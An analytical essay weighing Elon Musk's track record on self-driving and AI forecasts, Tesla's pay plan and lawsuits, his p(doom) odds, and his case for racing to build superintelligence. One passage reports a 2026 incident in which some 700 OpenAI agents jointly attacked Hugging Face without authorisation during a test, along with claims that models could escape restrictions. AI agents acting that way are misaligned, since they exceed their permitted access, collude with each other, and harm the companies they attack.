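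The planning fallacy applies to one's own projects, and Buehler and colleagues found that observers overestimated how long other people would take. Musk's dates for AI smarter than any human were also too early, even though any laboratory could have built it, so the planning fallacy can't explain all of his errors. It might explain why his errors about Tesla's cars were larger, if it adds to a more general optimism about technology.

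A financial motive could also explain the AI dates. Musk moved his date from 2029 to 2025 between May 2022 and March 2024, and by the second forecast he had founded xAI and needed investors for it. But ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts and gave everyone a reason to expect faster progress. His 2020 forecast was also just as early, when he had left OpenAI and had not yet founded xAI.

### The 2025 pay plan

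Musk's financial interest in Tesla's future products became more explicit on 6 November 2025, when shareholders approved a new pay plan for him with about 77% of the votes cast. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025) sets out the terms.

| Part of the plan | Terms |
|---|---|
| Award | 423,743,904 shares, in 12 equal tranches |
| Market value | $2 trillion for the first tranche, rising in steps of $500 billion to $6.5 trillion, then $7.5 trillion and $8.5 trillion |
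| Product goals | 20 million vehicles delivered; 10 million active FSD subscriptions; 1 million robots delivered; 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation |
| Profit goals | Adjusted annual earnings of $50, $80, $130, $210, $300 and $400 billion, with the last required three times |
| Time limit | Ten years from 3 September 2025 |

The four product goals and eight profit goals make twelve operational milestones. The profit goals are based on earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and some other items, including pay in shares. The first tranche requires a market value of $2 trillion and any one milestone, the second requires $2.5 trillion and any two, and so on. For the last two tranches, Musk must also prepare a plan for his succession.

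Some definitions are generous. A robot can be any mobile product that uses AI and isn't a vehicle, so it doesn't have to be humanoid or do useful work. A robot counts as delivered when control of it first passes to a third party. The subscription goal doesn't require unsupervised driving. A robotaxi, however, must carry passengers "without a human driver in the vehicle", and Tesla must average a million of them over three months.

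Musk could earn the first tranche without Tesla making any robots. The vehicle goal counts every car Tesla has ever delivered. According to a newspaper article that Tesla filed with regulators, meeting it requires average sales of 1.2 million a year through 2035, well below Tesla's recent rate. The harder condition is a market value of $2 trillion. At that value, the first tranche would be worth roughly $8 billion to Musk, because Tesla pays him only for the rise above $334.09 a share.

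The award also makes an exception for events outside Tesla's control, including laws that restrict robotaxis, robots or FSD. If such an event substantially harms Tesla's ability to reach one of those product goals, Musk can earn tranches from September 2028 on market value alone. He has often said that regulators might delay the products he forecasts, and under this clause he could still earn his shares despite such a delay.

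So Musk gains if investors believe that robotaxis and robots are close. But a forecast that lifts the share price for a week won't earn him shares under the plan, because Tesla's average market value must meet the target over both six months and 30 days. He must then keep the shares for five years. The plan also can't explain forecasts he made before 2025, though he had a large stake in Tesla throughout.

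Musk's early dates fit a financial motive, but they also fit all the other explanations. Statements that could hurt the share price are more informative. Musk admitted that Hardware 3 cars can't drive unsupervised and warned that robot production would grow slowly at first, and someone who said whatever raised the price would have avoided both statements.

The plan gives Tesla until 2035 to operate a million robotaxis, the number Musk had forecast for 2020. Tesla's directors evidently didn't base the deadline on his predicted dates, though every goal has the same ten-year limit and some could be met much sooner.

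### Puffery and sincerity

Investors sued in February 2023, in *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, alleging that Tesla and Musk had misled them about self-driving between 2019 and 2023. The judge dismissed the case in September 2024 and called several of the statements about timelines and safety "corporate puffery". According to the court order quoted by Electrek, the term covers optimism so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it.

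When a court calls a statement puffery, it is judging how a reasonable listener would treat the statement, not whether the speaker believed it. The court can dismiss a claim over the same words whether the speaker was sincere or lying. The label also suits a general boast better than a forecast with a number and a year.

The investors appealed, and in December 2025 three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the dismissal without relying on puffery. They held that at least four of the eight timeline statements were clearly opinions, and that the investors had not adequately alleged that Musk disbelieved them. They also rejected the argument that his financial motive showed an intent to deceive. He had sold a large part of his available shares, but he needed cash to buy Twitter. He also sold only after the disclosures that the investors said had corrected the record, while someone inflating the price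 in order to sell would normally have sold before them.

The panel later refused to rehear the case, as Mealey's reported in *9th Circuit Won’t Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026).

This outcome is slightly better evidence of sincerity than a finding of puffery, but the judges did not find that Musk was sincere. They found that the investors had failed to make an adequate case that he wasn't, and the suit ended before the investors could demand Tesla's internal documents. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that Musk had disbelieved his dates, and that investors in such a case would find good evidence of it 30% of the time. (Both numbers are illustrative.) If they never find such evidence against a sincere speaker, their failure should lower the 50% to

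$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 41\%$$

Tesla lost a California case over its product names and advertising claims. In December 2025 the state's DMV adopted an administrative judge's conclusion that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading names for driver assistance and broke state law (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla's website had also said the system was designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

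The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The California DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension began. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. The DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided the suspension.

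Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the judge's conclusion that Tesla's naming followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". Tesla had argued that the DMV had known about the names for years. The judge's finding makes it more plausible that Tesla was willing to let customers believe too much. But someone can sincerely give a wrong date, while a company can't excuse a misleading name as optimism, because it knows what its cars can do today.

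A separate class action by Tesla buyers could reveal more if it reaches trial. In March 2026, Tesla was asking the Ninth Circuit to reverse the class certification, arguing that the plaintiff had not shown that buyers saw the disputed claims (Mealey's, *Tesla Says Certified Class Did Not Prove Members Saw ‘Self-Driving’ Claim* (2026)).

### Other executives, and the press

Google co-founder Sergey Brin was also too early about driverless cars. In 2012 he promised them for everyone in five years, according to Marcus's *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public* (2024). Fourteen years later, Waymo operates in only about 15 US cities, so Brin's slip ratio is at least 2.8, within the range of Musk's ratios for self-driving. Two executives at competing companies made similar mistakes about the same technology, which suggests that Musk's dates were early partly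 because he underestimated how hard driving is to automate.

On AI in general, Shane Legg of DeepMind kept his forecast at 2028, while Musk's single-year forecasts repeatedly failed to come true by their dates. In 2025, Anthropic forecast AI at the level of Nobel winners. That forecast is almost due, and it was nearly as bold as Musk's at the time.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is harder to score. In January 2025 he wrote, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI", and two weeks later he walked the claim back, as Marcus recounts in *Breaking news AGI is not imminent*. The quoted claim doesn't include a date to check. Musk would look better if he made equally grand claims without naming a year. These examples are too few to show whether Musk is less accurate than other executives.

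Marcus argues that people can make such claims with little consequence because the media "only very rarely" challenge them. He says that journalists took years to question Musk on driverless cars and that hardly anyone reminds Brin of his forecast. In his view, hype attracts investors' money and misleads governments. He and Wadhwa had already accused Musk in 2022 of misleading the public about how far AI still had to go.

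Press coverage may partly explain the early dates. Many reports of a new Musk forecast give the new date without mentioning his earlier ones, and a forecaster who gets a headline each time and faces no penalty for a miss has little reason to be careful. But some journalists did check his record. Jalopnik compared his 2018 forecast of a coast-to-coast drive with an earlier one, and the New York Times later checked hundreds of his goals. Those checks don't seem to have changed his habits, so more scrutiny might help readers more than it would improve his forecasts.

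### Which explanations survive

Motivating staff can't be the main reason for Musk's public dates. He has described them as even-odds estimates, and the one time he clearly separated a forecast from an internal goal, the forecast also failed. The timing of his share sales doesn't fit well with a plan to inflate the share price and sell before bad news. Misjudging the technology probably explains much of his error on driving and AI, but not why he didn't adjust after the first few misses, as he should have.

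The evidence doesn't show whether Musk's optimism is sincere or persists because he profits from it. People more easily believe things that benefit them, so he may have believed every date he gave, even if he would have chosen later ones had he owned no Tesla shares. Any private estimates he wrote down before his announcements would help settle the question. Bets would also help, but he has not accepted Marcus's offers to bet.

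Tesla builds the Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel or pedals that would be nearly worthless if the self-driving software never worked. That investment is good evidence that Musk expects driverless cars to succeed eventually. It is much weaker evidence that he believed the dates he gave, because the Cybercab would be a sensible investment even if he privately expected success several years later than he said.

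## What the record implies for his risk warnings

Musk has warned about AI for about as long as he has been forecasting it. In August 2014 he recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The same year he called it "our biggest existential threat", as Fortune (2022) recounts. His record with dates gives people a reason to take such warnings less seriously. Spelled out, the argument is:

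1. Musk's dated forecasts about AI are unreliable.
2. Someone who is unreliable about one kind of claim is probably unreliable about related kinds.
3. His warnings about AI rest on his dated forecasts.
4. So his warnings deserve less weight than the same warnings from someone with a better record.

Wadhwa and Marcus argued along these lines in 2022. They wrote that people listen when Musk talks, asked whether they should, and mentioned the self-driving taxis he had promised. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, published after an interview with him in July 2026, takes the other side, calling his predictions "worth taking seriously" because he is doing more than any other entrepreneur to shape the future. His influence is a good reason to know what he believes, since he will spend a great deal of money acting on it, but it doesn't make his beliefs about danger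 more likely to be true. The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us* appeals to his standing more directly, calling him "our species' leading AI pioneer". That appeal is also weak, because Musk has founded and funded AI laboratories but is not an AI researcher.

Musk's dates are clearly unreliable, since nearly all of those he gave for unsupervised driving and for AI smarter than any human were too early. The other two steps of the argument are more doubtful.

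### How much his dates should move anyone

Listeners could learn almost nothing from Musk's yearly self-driving forecasts. Suppose his AI forecasts are slightly more informative, because he always says "within a year" when an event really is less than a year away, and says it only 95% of the time when it isn't. A listener who thought there was a 10% chance before he spoke should now think

$$\frac{0.10 \times 1}{0.10 \times 1 + 0.90 \times 0.95} \approx 10.5\%$$

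Another forecaster says "within a year" 80% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false. If she says it, the same listener should think

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.10} \approx 47\%$$

With these illustrative numbers, the likelihood ratio is about 1.05 for Musk and 8 for the other forecaster. Her warnings are therefore far more useful, even though she misses a fifth of the events that happen and he predicts all of them.

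The listener should therefore ignore Musk's date and stay at 10%, not drop to 2% on the grounds that he is always wrong. His forecast would be evidence against the event only if he made it more often when it was false than when it was true. If he said "within a year" 50% of the time when it was true and 95% of the time when it was false, the listener should drop from 10% to 5.5%. But nothing in his record suggests that he makes such forecasts less often as an event approaches.

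By the same reasoning, his informative statements are the ones he seldom makes. In 2014 Musk wrote that he was "normally super pro-technology" and had never raised the issue of AI until recent months. A warning from an enthusiast is better evidence than one from a habitual pessimist, so his first warnings gave people some reason to worry. He has now repeated them for twelve years, so another one adds very little evidence.

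### Does a bad record carry over?

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists the evidence a layperson can use to choose between experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. Musk's track record is enough to judge the dates he predicts. But nobody has a track record of predicting catastrophes caused by AI, so the question is whether his record on other subjects is a good substitute.

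A tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 provides some evidence that how well people predict the next few years has little to do with how worried they are about extinction. The institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity, including experts in relevant fields and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate short-term predictions. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares each person's accuracy on those 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risk, and reports correlations that were all close to zero.

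This is only weak evidence against assuming that a bad record carries over, because the participants were all fairly good. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, while educated members of the public scored 1.82 below the median participant. Comparing people of such similar ability is a poor test of whether ability matters. The study also couldn't show whose estimates of risk were right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that using track records can make short-term forecasts much more accurate, but that nobody has yet worked out how to extend this to distant events.

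Even if Musk's bad judgement carries over to his risk warnings, it isn't clear whether it makes his estimate of the risk too high or too low. He says he is optimistic about time frames. If he is equally optimistic about how things will turn out, the true chance of catastrophe is higher than he thinks. If his fault is that he overrates what AI will be able to do, the true chance is probably lower. When a speaker is unreliable, listeners should rely more on other evidence, which may support a higher or lower figure than his.

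### When it arrives, and how dangerous it is

A warning about AI combines a belief about when powerful AI will arrive with a belief about what it will do. Let $A$ be the arrival, within ten years, of AI capable of causing a catastrophe, and $C$ the catastrophe itself. Then

$$P(C \text{ within ten years}) = P(A) \times P(C \mid A)$$

Musk's dates affect only $P(A)$. In July 2026 he told The Economist that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years, according to the transcript in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). That prediction puts $P(A)$ close to 1. Someone who accepted a 15% chance of catastrophe on that basis, but then decided that Musk's dates were uninformative and that arrival within ten years was 50% likely, should halve the figure to 7.5%.

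The other 7.5 points don't disappear, because the AI may still arrive later. If it arrives in 2046 and is just as dangerous, people will face the same risk but will have had more time to prepare. They might use that time to make AI safer, which would reduce $P(C \mid A)$ as well. Musk's dates therefore matter much more for judging how urgent the problem is than for judging whether it exists.

Some of his warnings do depend on his forecasts. The best example is his March 2018 talk at the SXSW festival, where he called digital superintelligence the "single, biggest existential crisis that we face", according to Futurism's *3 Takeaways From Elon Musk’s SXSW Talk (and One Song)*. MedCity News reported that his evidence for how fast AI was improving was AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself for four hours and then beat the best existing chess program. He said self-driving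 was improving at the same rate, and that by the end of 2019 it would cover essentially all modes of driving and be at least 100 to 200% safer than a person.

The failure of Musk's driving forecast also weakens his warning about superintelligence, because he inferred both from the same speed of progress. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise in as many simulated games as needed, but no simulation reproduces a city street perfectly. Fast progress at chess was therefore a poor guide to progress at driving and to how soon superintelligence would come.

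But AlphaZero's speed doesn't show how a superintelligence would treat people, and Musk has other arguments about that. He said in the July interview that AI would be further above humans than humans are above chimpanzees, and that it is hard to imagine chimpanzees being in charge. Anyone can assess this comparison without trusting Musk. An obvious weakness is that people choose how to train AI, whereas chimpanzees did not design humans. The comparison still has some force if training doesn't reliably produce the behaviour developers want.

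In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* reports that by September Musk was also citing this attack and arguing that sufficiently advanced models could escape the restrictions people place on them. His example was an AI that takes control of military systems and orders a nuclear launch. The attack happened whether or not Musk is right about 2027, so his record doesn't weaken his warning about models escaping restrictions. But Musk himself extrapolated from a cyberattack to a nuclear launch, and that step needs a separate argument.

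### The warning of 2014

In November 2014, Musk gave an early warning of "seriously dangerous" AI in five years. It appeared on the essay website Edge.org, in a comment under a piece about AI by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, and soon disappeared. According to SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI*, Musk had meant the comment to stay private. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* reported that his spokespeople acknowledged it.

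In both copies, Musk wrote that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe" and added "10 years at most". The opening words include "artificial intelligence" in the IBTimes UK copy and "artificial general intelligence" in the SlashGear copy. The difference hardly matters, because he said in both that he was not referring to narrow AI, the kind that does a single task. A fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot would therefore not fulfil the forecast.

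It is less clear whether he predicted a dangerous event or only the risk of one. Fortune's 2022 summary says that humanity had five to ten years "until something dangerous happened", but Musk wrote about "the risk" of such an event. He may have meant only that general AI would be capable of something seriously dangerous by then.

If Musk predicted an event, he was wrong. In November 2019, hardly any AI could be called general. By November 2024, millions of people used general-purpose chatbots, and some used them to cheat or deceive others, but no such system was known to have caused a disaster. If he predicted only a risk, no outcome could have shown whether he was right, because a risk can be real even if nothing happens, so he shouldn't get credit for the forecast.

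The attack on Hugging Face is the closest thing so far to what he described. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. These were general-purpose models acting together against a real company, without anyone's authorisation. If the attack counts as "seriously dangerous", it came about 11.7 years after the comment, which gives

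$$\text{slip ratio} = \frac{11.7}{5} \approx 2.3 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{11.7}{10} \approx 1.2$$

The lower figure uses his outer limit, which he would have missed by 20 months. That is a smaller miss than most of those in his forecasts about unsupervised driving. But the agents broke into computer systems and are not known to have hurt anyone, and Musk probably had something worse in mind in 2014. It seems fairest to say that he missed the date but deserves some credit for the kind of danger he described.

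He may still have been closer than some of his critics. Reese replied to the comment in Entrepreneur, writing that "the kind of technology we see in the movies" was at least a century away. After the events of 2026, that estimate looks like a larger error than five years.

### Odds that nobody can score

Musk has also put numbers on the chance that AI ends badly, often called "p(doom)".

| Said | What he gave odds on | Chance it goes badly | Period |
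|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2017 | Success in making AI safe, "five to 10 percent" | 90–95%, if failure means catastrophe | None |
| Oct 2024 | AI "goes bad" | 10–20% | None |
| 2025 | Killer robots annihilating humanity | 10–20% | "five to ten years" |
| July 2026 | The risk from AI and robots | "not zero" | None |
| Sept 2026 | A bad scenario for AI | About 10% | None |

The Independent reported the first figure, from a talk to the staff of Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company. *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance that AI ‘goes bad’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) gives the second. The Spectator quotes the 2025 odds from an interview with Senator Ted Cruz, and Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* reports the latest, from an interview with China Media Group.

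Taken at face value, Musk's odds have improved enormously since 2017. He may have been answering different questions in 2017 and 2024, because AI that nobody has made safe might still do no great harm. But for the two answers to agree, he would have to think that such AI would lead to catastrophe only about one time in six. The Next Web's *Elon Musk basically confirms AI is coming to eradicate the human race* (2017) took him to mean that catastrophe was much more likely than that.

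The change since 2024 is much smaller, from 10–20% to the bottom of that range. In July The Economist's editor twice asked Musk about the earlier figure. The first time he said the risk was "not zero", and the second time he talked about the heat death of the universe. According to the summary published with the transcript, he "maintained" the 10–20%, but he gave no number in either answer. He explained that he had decided to "look on the bright side", and that he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to.

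Neither explanation is evidence that AI has become safer. Being unable to prevent something doesn't make it less likely. The Economist says his optimism "conveniently serves his own interests", since he sells AI and robots. Musk recorded the interview the day before OpenAI disclosed the July attack, according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026). Two months later he cited the attack as a reason for concern, but the 10% risk he gave that September was no higher than before. An event that worried him should have raised his estimate, unless something else had reassured him. He may pick a round number that suits the conversation.

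These odds can't be scored as his driving forecasts can, partly because he hasn't said which outcome they refer to. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people use "doom" for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Musk's figure is 10 to 20% if only extinction counts, but his July remark that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years implies a chance above 50% if losing control counts too.

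The 2025 version has a definite event and a period, but even that one will reveal little. If the event happens, nobody will be left to give Musk his score. If it doesn't, people will have learned almost nothing about whether he was right. Take someone who in 2025 thought it equally likely that the true risk over ten years was 15% or 1%. If humanity is still here in 2035, that person should put the chance that the risk was 1% at

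$$\frac{0.99}{0.99 + 0.85} \approx 54\%$$

Ten years of survival would change this person's estimate by only four points. Yann LeCun says that any p(doom) figure is a wild guess, but he makes a rough guess himself when he says that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

### Other people who give the same warning

A common reply to the argument for discounting Musk's warnings is that doing so hardly matters, because better-qualified people say the same thing. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, puts the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10–20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Fortune (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, estimates a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance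 AI 'could kill all humans'*).

Goldman points out that agreement among experts is strong evidence only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Amodei and Hubinger both work at Anthropic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Hinton left Google in 2023 and has no AI company to promote, so the suspicion of fear marketing doesn't apply to him.

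Only some of the people with better records agree with Musk. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters, who had the best general forecasting records, were the least worried. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the experts, according to Longterm Wiki. The low end of Musk's range is 26 times the superforecasters' figure, and his 2025 odds covered a shorter period, ten years at most.

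The superforecasters were also worse than the experts at predicting AI progress. On four measures, they gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, against 24.6% for the experts. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. These were mistakes about how soon AI would reach a certain ability. If such mistakes don't refute Musk's views about danger, they don't refute the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk either.

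AI researchers know the technology, but that doesn't make them good at estimating such probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, warns that its participants have no known skill at forecasting in general. In an extreme case it cites from a related study, college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw example odds of other unlikely events.

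Still, the reply is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the danger because Musk is the one warning of it. If he had never mentioned AI, Hinton and the superforecasters would disagree just as much, and the attack on Hugging Face would be just as worrying.

### False alarms and precaution

Bad warnings can do harm even when the danger is real. Wadhwa and Marcus worried that the idea of an imminent leap in AI could make some people panic, especially since Musk had told an audience at MIT that developing AI was "summoning the demon". People may also stop listening. Musk insisted in his 2014 comment that this was "not a case of crying wolf", but he had attached a date to the warning, so the public could decide that he was crying wolf if the date passed without the danger appearing.

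In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the villagers are right that the boy's cry is not evidence either way, but they mistakenly conclude that there is no wolf and stop watching the sheep.

If a warning of a 10% risk is accurate, nothing should happen nine times out of ten, so an uneventful outcome doesn't make it a false alarm. Most people don't judge warnings this way, so someone who gives one has to state the probability every time and avoid deadlines he doesn't believe in. Musk's undated odds are less likely to look foolish later, but they are impossible to check. So far he doesn't seem to have lost his political audience over his missed predictions. In September 2026 Cruz was still repeating Musk's 10–20% estimate, as the headline of TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) shows.

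Governments have a reason to act even if they don't accept Musk's figure. A precaution is worth taking if the harm it can be expected to prevent outweighs its drawbacks. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths. The experts' 3% means 240 million, and the superforecasters' 0.38% means about 30 million. Even on the lowest estimate, a measure that removed one thousandth of the risk would save about 30,000 lives in expectation.

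The objection to this argument is that it can justify almost anything. Multiplying even an invented probability of extinction by 8 billion people can give a large number of expected deaths. If a change of wording can shift people's estimates by nearly six orders of magnitude, a 10% estimate could become roughly one in ten million, and the expected deaths would fall from 800 million to 800. An expensive precaution, such as halting AI development for years, therefore needs better support than anyone's stated odds.

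Precautions with small downsides need much less evidence to justify them. In July Musk proposed that leading laboratories, including Chinese ones, get a week or two to inspect each other's newest models before release and report any dangers to Washington and Beijing. Rivals might exaggerate the dangers they find or miss the ones that matter, but the July attack is reason enough to try the inspections and accept the short delay to each model.

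## What the record implies for his case for racing

Musk wants every leading laboratory to submit to inspections, but he also wants his own to build superintelligence before the others do. Racing needs much better support than inspections, which have small downsides, because it could itself make a catastrophe more likely. His case for racing, pieced together from what he has said since 2023, is that superintelligence is near and nobody can stop it, that another developer with better aims would make the outcome safer, and that xAI can catch up in time to be that developer.

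### From the pause letter to xAI

In March 2023 Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), as Perrigo (2023) reported in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*. The signatories asked all laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's new model, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. They complained of an "out-of-control race" and wrote that decisions about AI's risks "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

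Musk launched xAI on 12 July, before a six-month pause would have ended. That evening he said he would "press pause" on digital superintelligence if he could, but "It doesn't seem like that is realistic", according to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China*. So he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way".

Founding xAI didn't break the terms of the pause, since the company had no model yet. His position on regulation had changed more. In March he had signed a call for a government moratorium if necessary, and in July he suggested that policymakers spend a few years learning about AI before overseeing it.

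Two days after the launch, Musk said there were "two choices, either be a spectator or a participant", and that a spectator can't do much to influence the outcome. He added, "You don't want to have a unipolar world where one company dominates in AI" (Hagy, 2023, *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing*). He later wrote that he had "resisted AI for too long" and "Now it is game on" (Outlook Business, *xAI CEO Musk Says He "Resisted AI Too Long"*).

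By July 2026 Musk no longer favored stopping AI. He told The Economist that if a stop button existed, "we probably shouldn't press it", because he thought AI would most likely bring abundance for everyone (*Elon Musk on AI*). His argument in 2023 was different: he presented building AI as second best to stopping it. If abundance is reason enough to go ahead, xAI can be worth building even if it doesn't make AI any safer.

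In August 2026 Musk spoke to the staff of Cursor, a maker of AI programming tools that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion. He told them that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, and that SpaceX's AI division therefore had to build it before other companies did. In *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, Landymore (2026) objects that if nobody can control AI in the end, it doesn't matter who builds it first.

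I don't think this objection works. Musk had already said in February, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, that humans would not be "in control of something that is vastly more intelligent than humans", but that they can try to give it the right values. A parent also loses control of a child eventually, and the upbringing still matters. But Musk's answer depends heavily on xAI being better than its competitors at instilling values.

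### How near, and how stoppable

When Musk launched xAI in 2023, he expected AI "smarter than any human at anything" within five or six years, which means 2028 or 2029. Two days later he called 2029 a pretty accurate date for AGI, "give or take a year", according to an xAI summary reproduced in the forum post *Elon Musk Announces xAI*. Both forecasts are still open. He made his failed forecast for 2025 eight months after these, so the company's founding rationale didn't depend on it.

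His more recent dates make racing look more urgent. In August 2026 he expected AI to be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027. One way to discount this date is to assume that it will keep slipping at the rate his earlier dates did. If an event is $h$ years away and its date slips at a constant rate $s$, the wait is

$$\frac{h}{1-s}$$

Musk's dates for AI smarter than any human have slipped by 0.3 to 0.6 years per year. With $h$ at about 1.4 years, the wait from August 2026 would be 2 to 3.5 years, so the event would fall between the middle of 2028 and the start of 2030. This is close to what he said in 2023. The calculation is crude because slip rates change, but the slippage adds between seven months and two years to $h$, enough for one to four pauses of the length he asked for in 2023.

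Other people have their own reasons for expecting powerful AI soon. Shane Legg had settled on 2028 long before Musk's recent forecasts, and Anthropic expected systems at the level of Nobel winners by early 2027. Anyone persuaded by their reasons can believe that superintelligence is near without trusting Musk. His record is a reason to discount only his own forecasts, though several of the other forecasters also run companies that benefit from the belief.

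The claim that nobody can stop AI is a forecast about governments and competitors, where Musk has much less of a record. He was right that the laboratories would not pause in 2023. The letter pointed out that society had paused other technologies, including human cloning and altering inherited genes. Those are weak precedents, because no company expected to earn trillions of dollars from human cloning.

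Still, racing is justified only if nobody can slow AI down, which is a stronger claim than that nobody can stop it. Musk doesn't seem to believe the stronger claim. At xAI's launch he accepted slowing down a little for safety, and he thought China would be open to an international framework. Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman who took part in the same discussion, doubted that Chinese leaders would slow their AI work even if they took the danger seriously. In July 2026 Musk proposed that the leading companies hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, according to Fortune (2026). If these companies can agree to hold back a model for two weeks while competitors inspect it, a longer delay would be harder to negotiate but not obviously impossible.

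The belief that AI can't be slowed is also partly self-fulfilling. Every developer who joins the race because nobody else will stop gives the others one more rival they can cite as a reason to continue.

### The same discount applied twice

Suppose that superintelligence may come early, meaning before governments and laboratories could agree on binding limits, or late, when they would have had time. If it comes early, another careful developer lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. If it comes late, another competitor has made the limits harder to agree on and raises the chance by 1.5 points. With a probability $p$ of early arrival, the benefit of racing in percentage points is

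$$2p - 1.5(1-p)$$

Now take a precaution such as inspections before release. Say they lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 points if superintelligence comes early and by 1 point if it comes late, because inspectors would have had time to get good at the job, and that the delays are as bad as 0.1 points of extra risk. The benefit is then

$$0.5p + (1-p) - 0.1$$

A listener who believes Musk's dates might put $p$ at 90%. One who ignores them might put it at 30%.

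| Chance of early arrival | Benefit of racing | Benefit of inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +1.65 points | +0.45 points |
| 30% | −0.45 points | +0.75 points |

The discount turns racing from a good idea into a bad one, while inspections are worth having either way. I made the numbers up, and the result depends on assuming that an extra competitor does harm when there is time to reach an agreement. Someone who thinks another careful developer always helps would race in both cases. So would someone who puts $p$ at 60% based on Legg's forecast and similar ones, since racing breaks even when $p$ is about 43%.

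### Would another developer make AI safer?

Musk has tried before to make AI safer by founding a competing lab. He wanted a counterweight to Google, and he and Sam Altman decided to found OpenAI at a dinner in Palo Alto, according to Walter Isaacson's account in TIME. They discussed whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones, and concluded that many competing systems would keep each other in check.

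In July 2026 he said that Anthropic's founders came out of OpenAI, that Anthropic now led the field, and that these events had "accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention". He also complained that OpenAI had become an $800 billion for-profit company, contrary to its mission. CursDeGuvernare's *Elon Musk, interviu* quotes his conclusion that all roads lead to acceleration, and that one can either be sad about it or join the club.

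By Musk's own account, OpenAI, the last laboratory he helped found for safety reasons, sped up the race and abandoned its aims. It is only one case, and he lost control of OpenAI, whereas he holds more than 80% of the votes at SpaceX. But it is the closest precedent. A counterweight was also needed more in 2015, when he thought Google had a near-monopoly, than in 2023, when OpenAI and Google were already competing.

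xAI's claim to have better aims rests on a theory of what makes an AI safe. Musk said at the launch that a "maximally curious" AI would be "pro-humanity" because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity". He preferred this to programming in morality, which requires someone to decide whose morality it should be and could, he thought, be turned upside down.

Being interesting to an AI would not give people much protection. A biologist may find mice more interesting than rocks and still experiment on them. Musk also gave an example that counts against his theory. In the same conversation he said that the most entertaining outcome is the most likely, and inferred that things would probably "get hot in the Pacific", meaning a conflict over Taiwan. If war is more entertaining than peace, an AI that wanted to see interesting things would not necessarily be safe for people.

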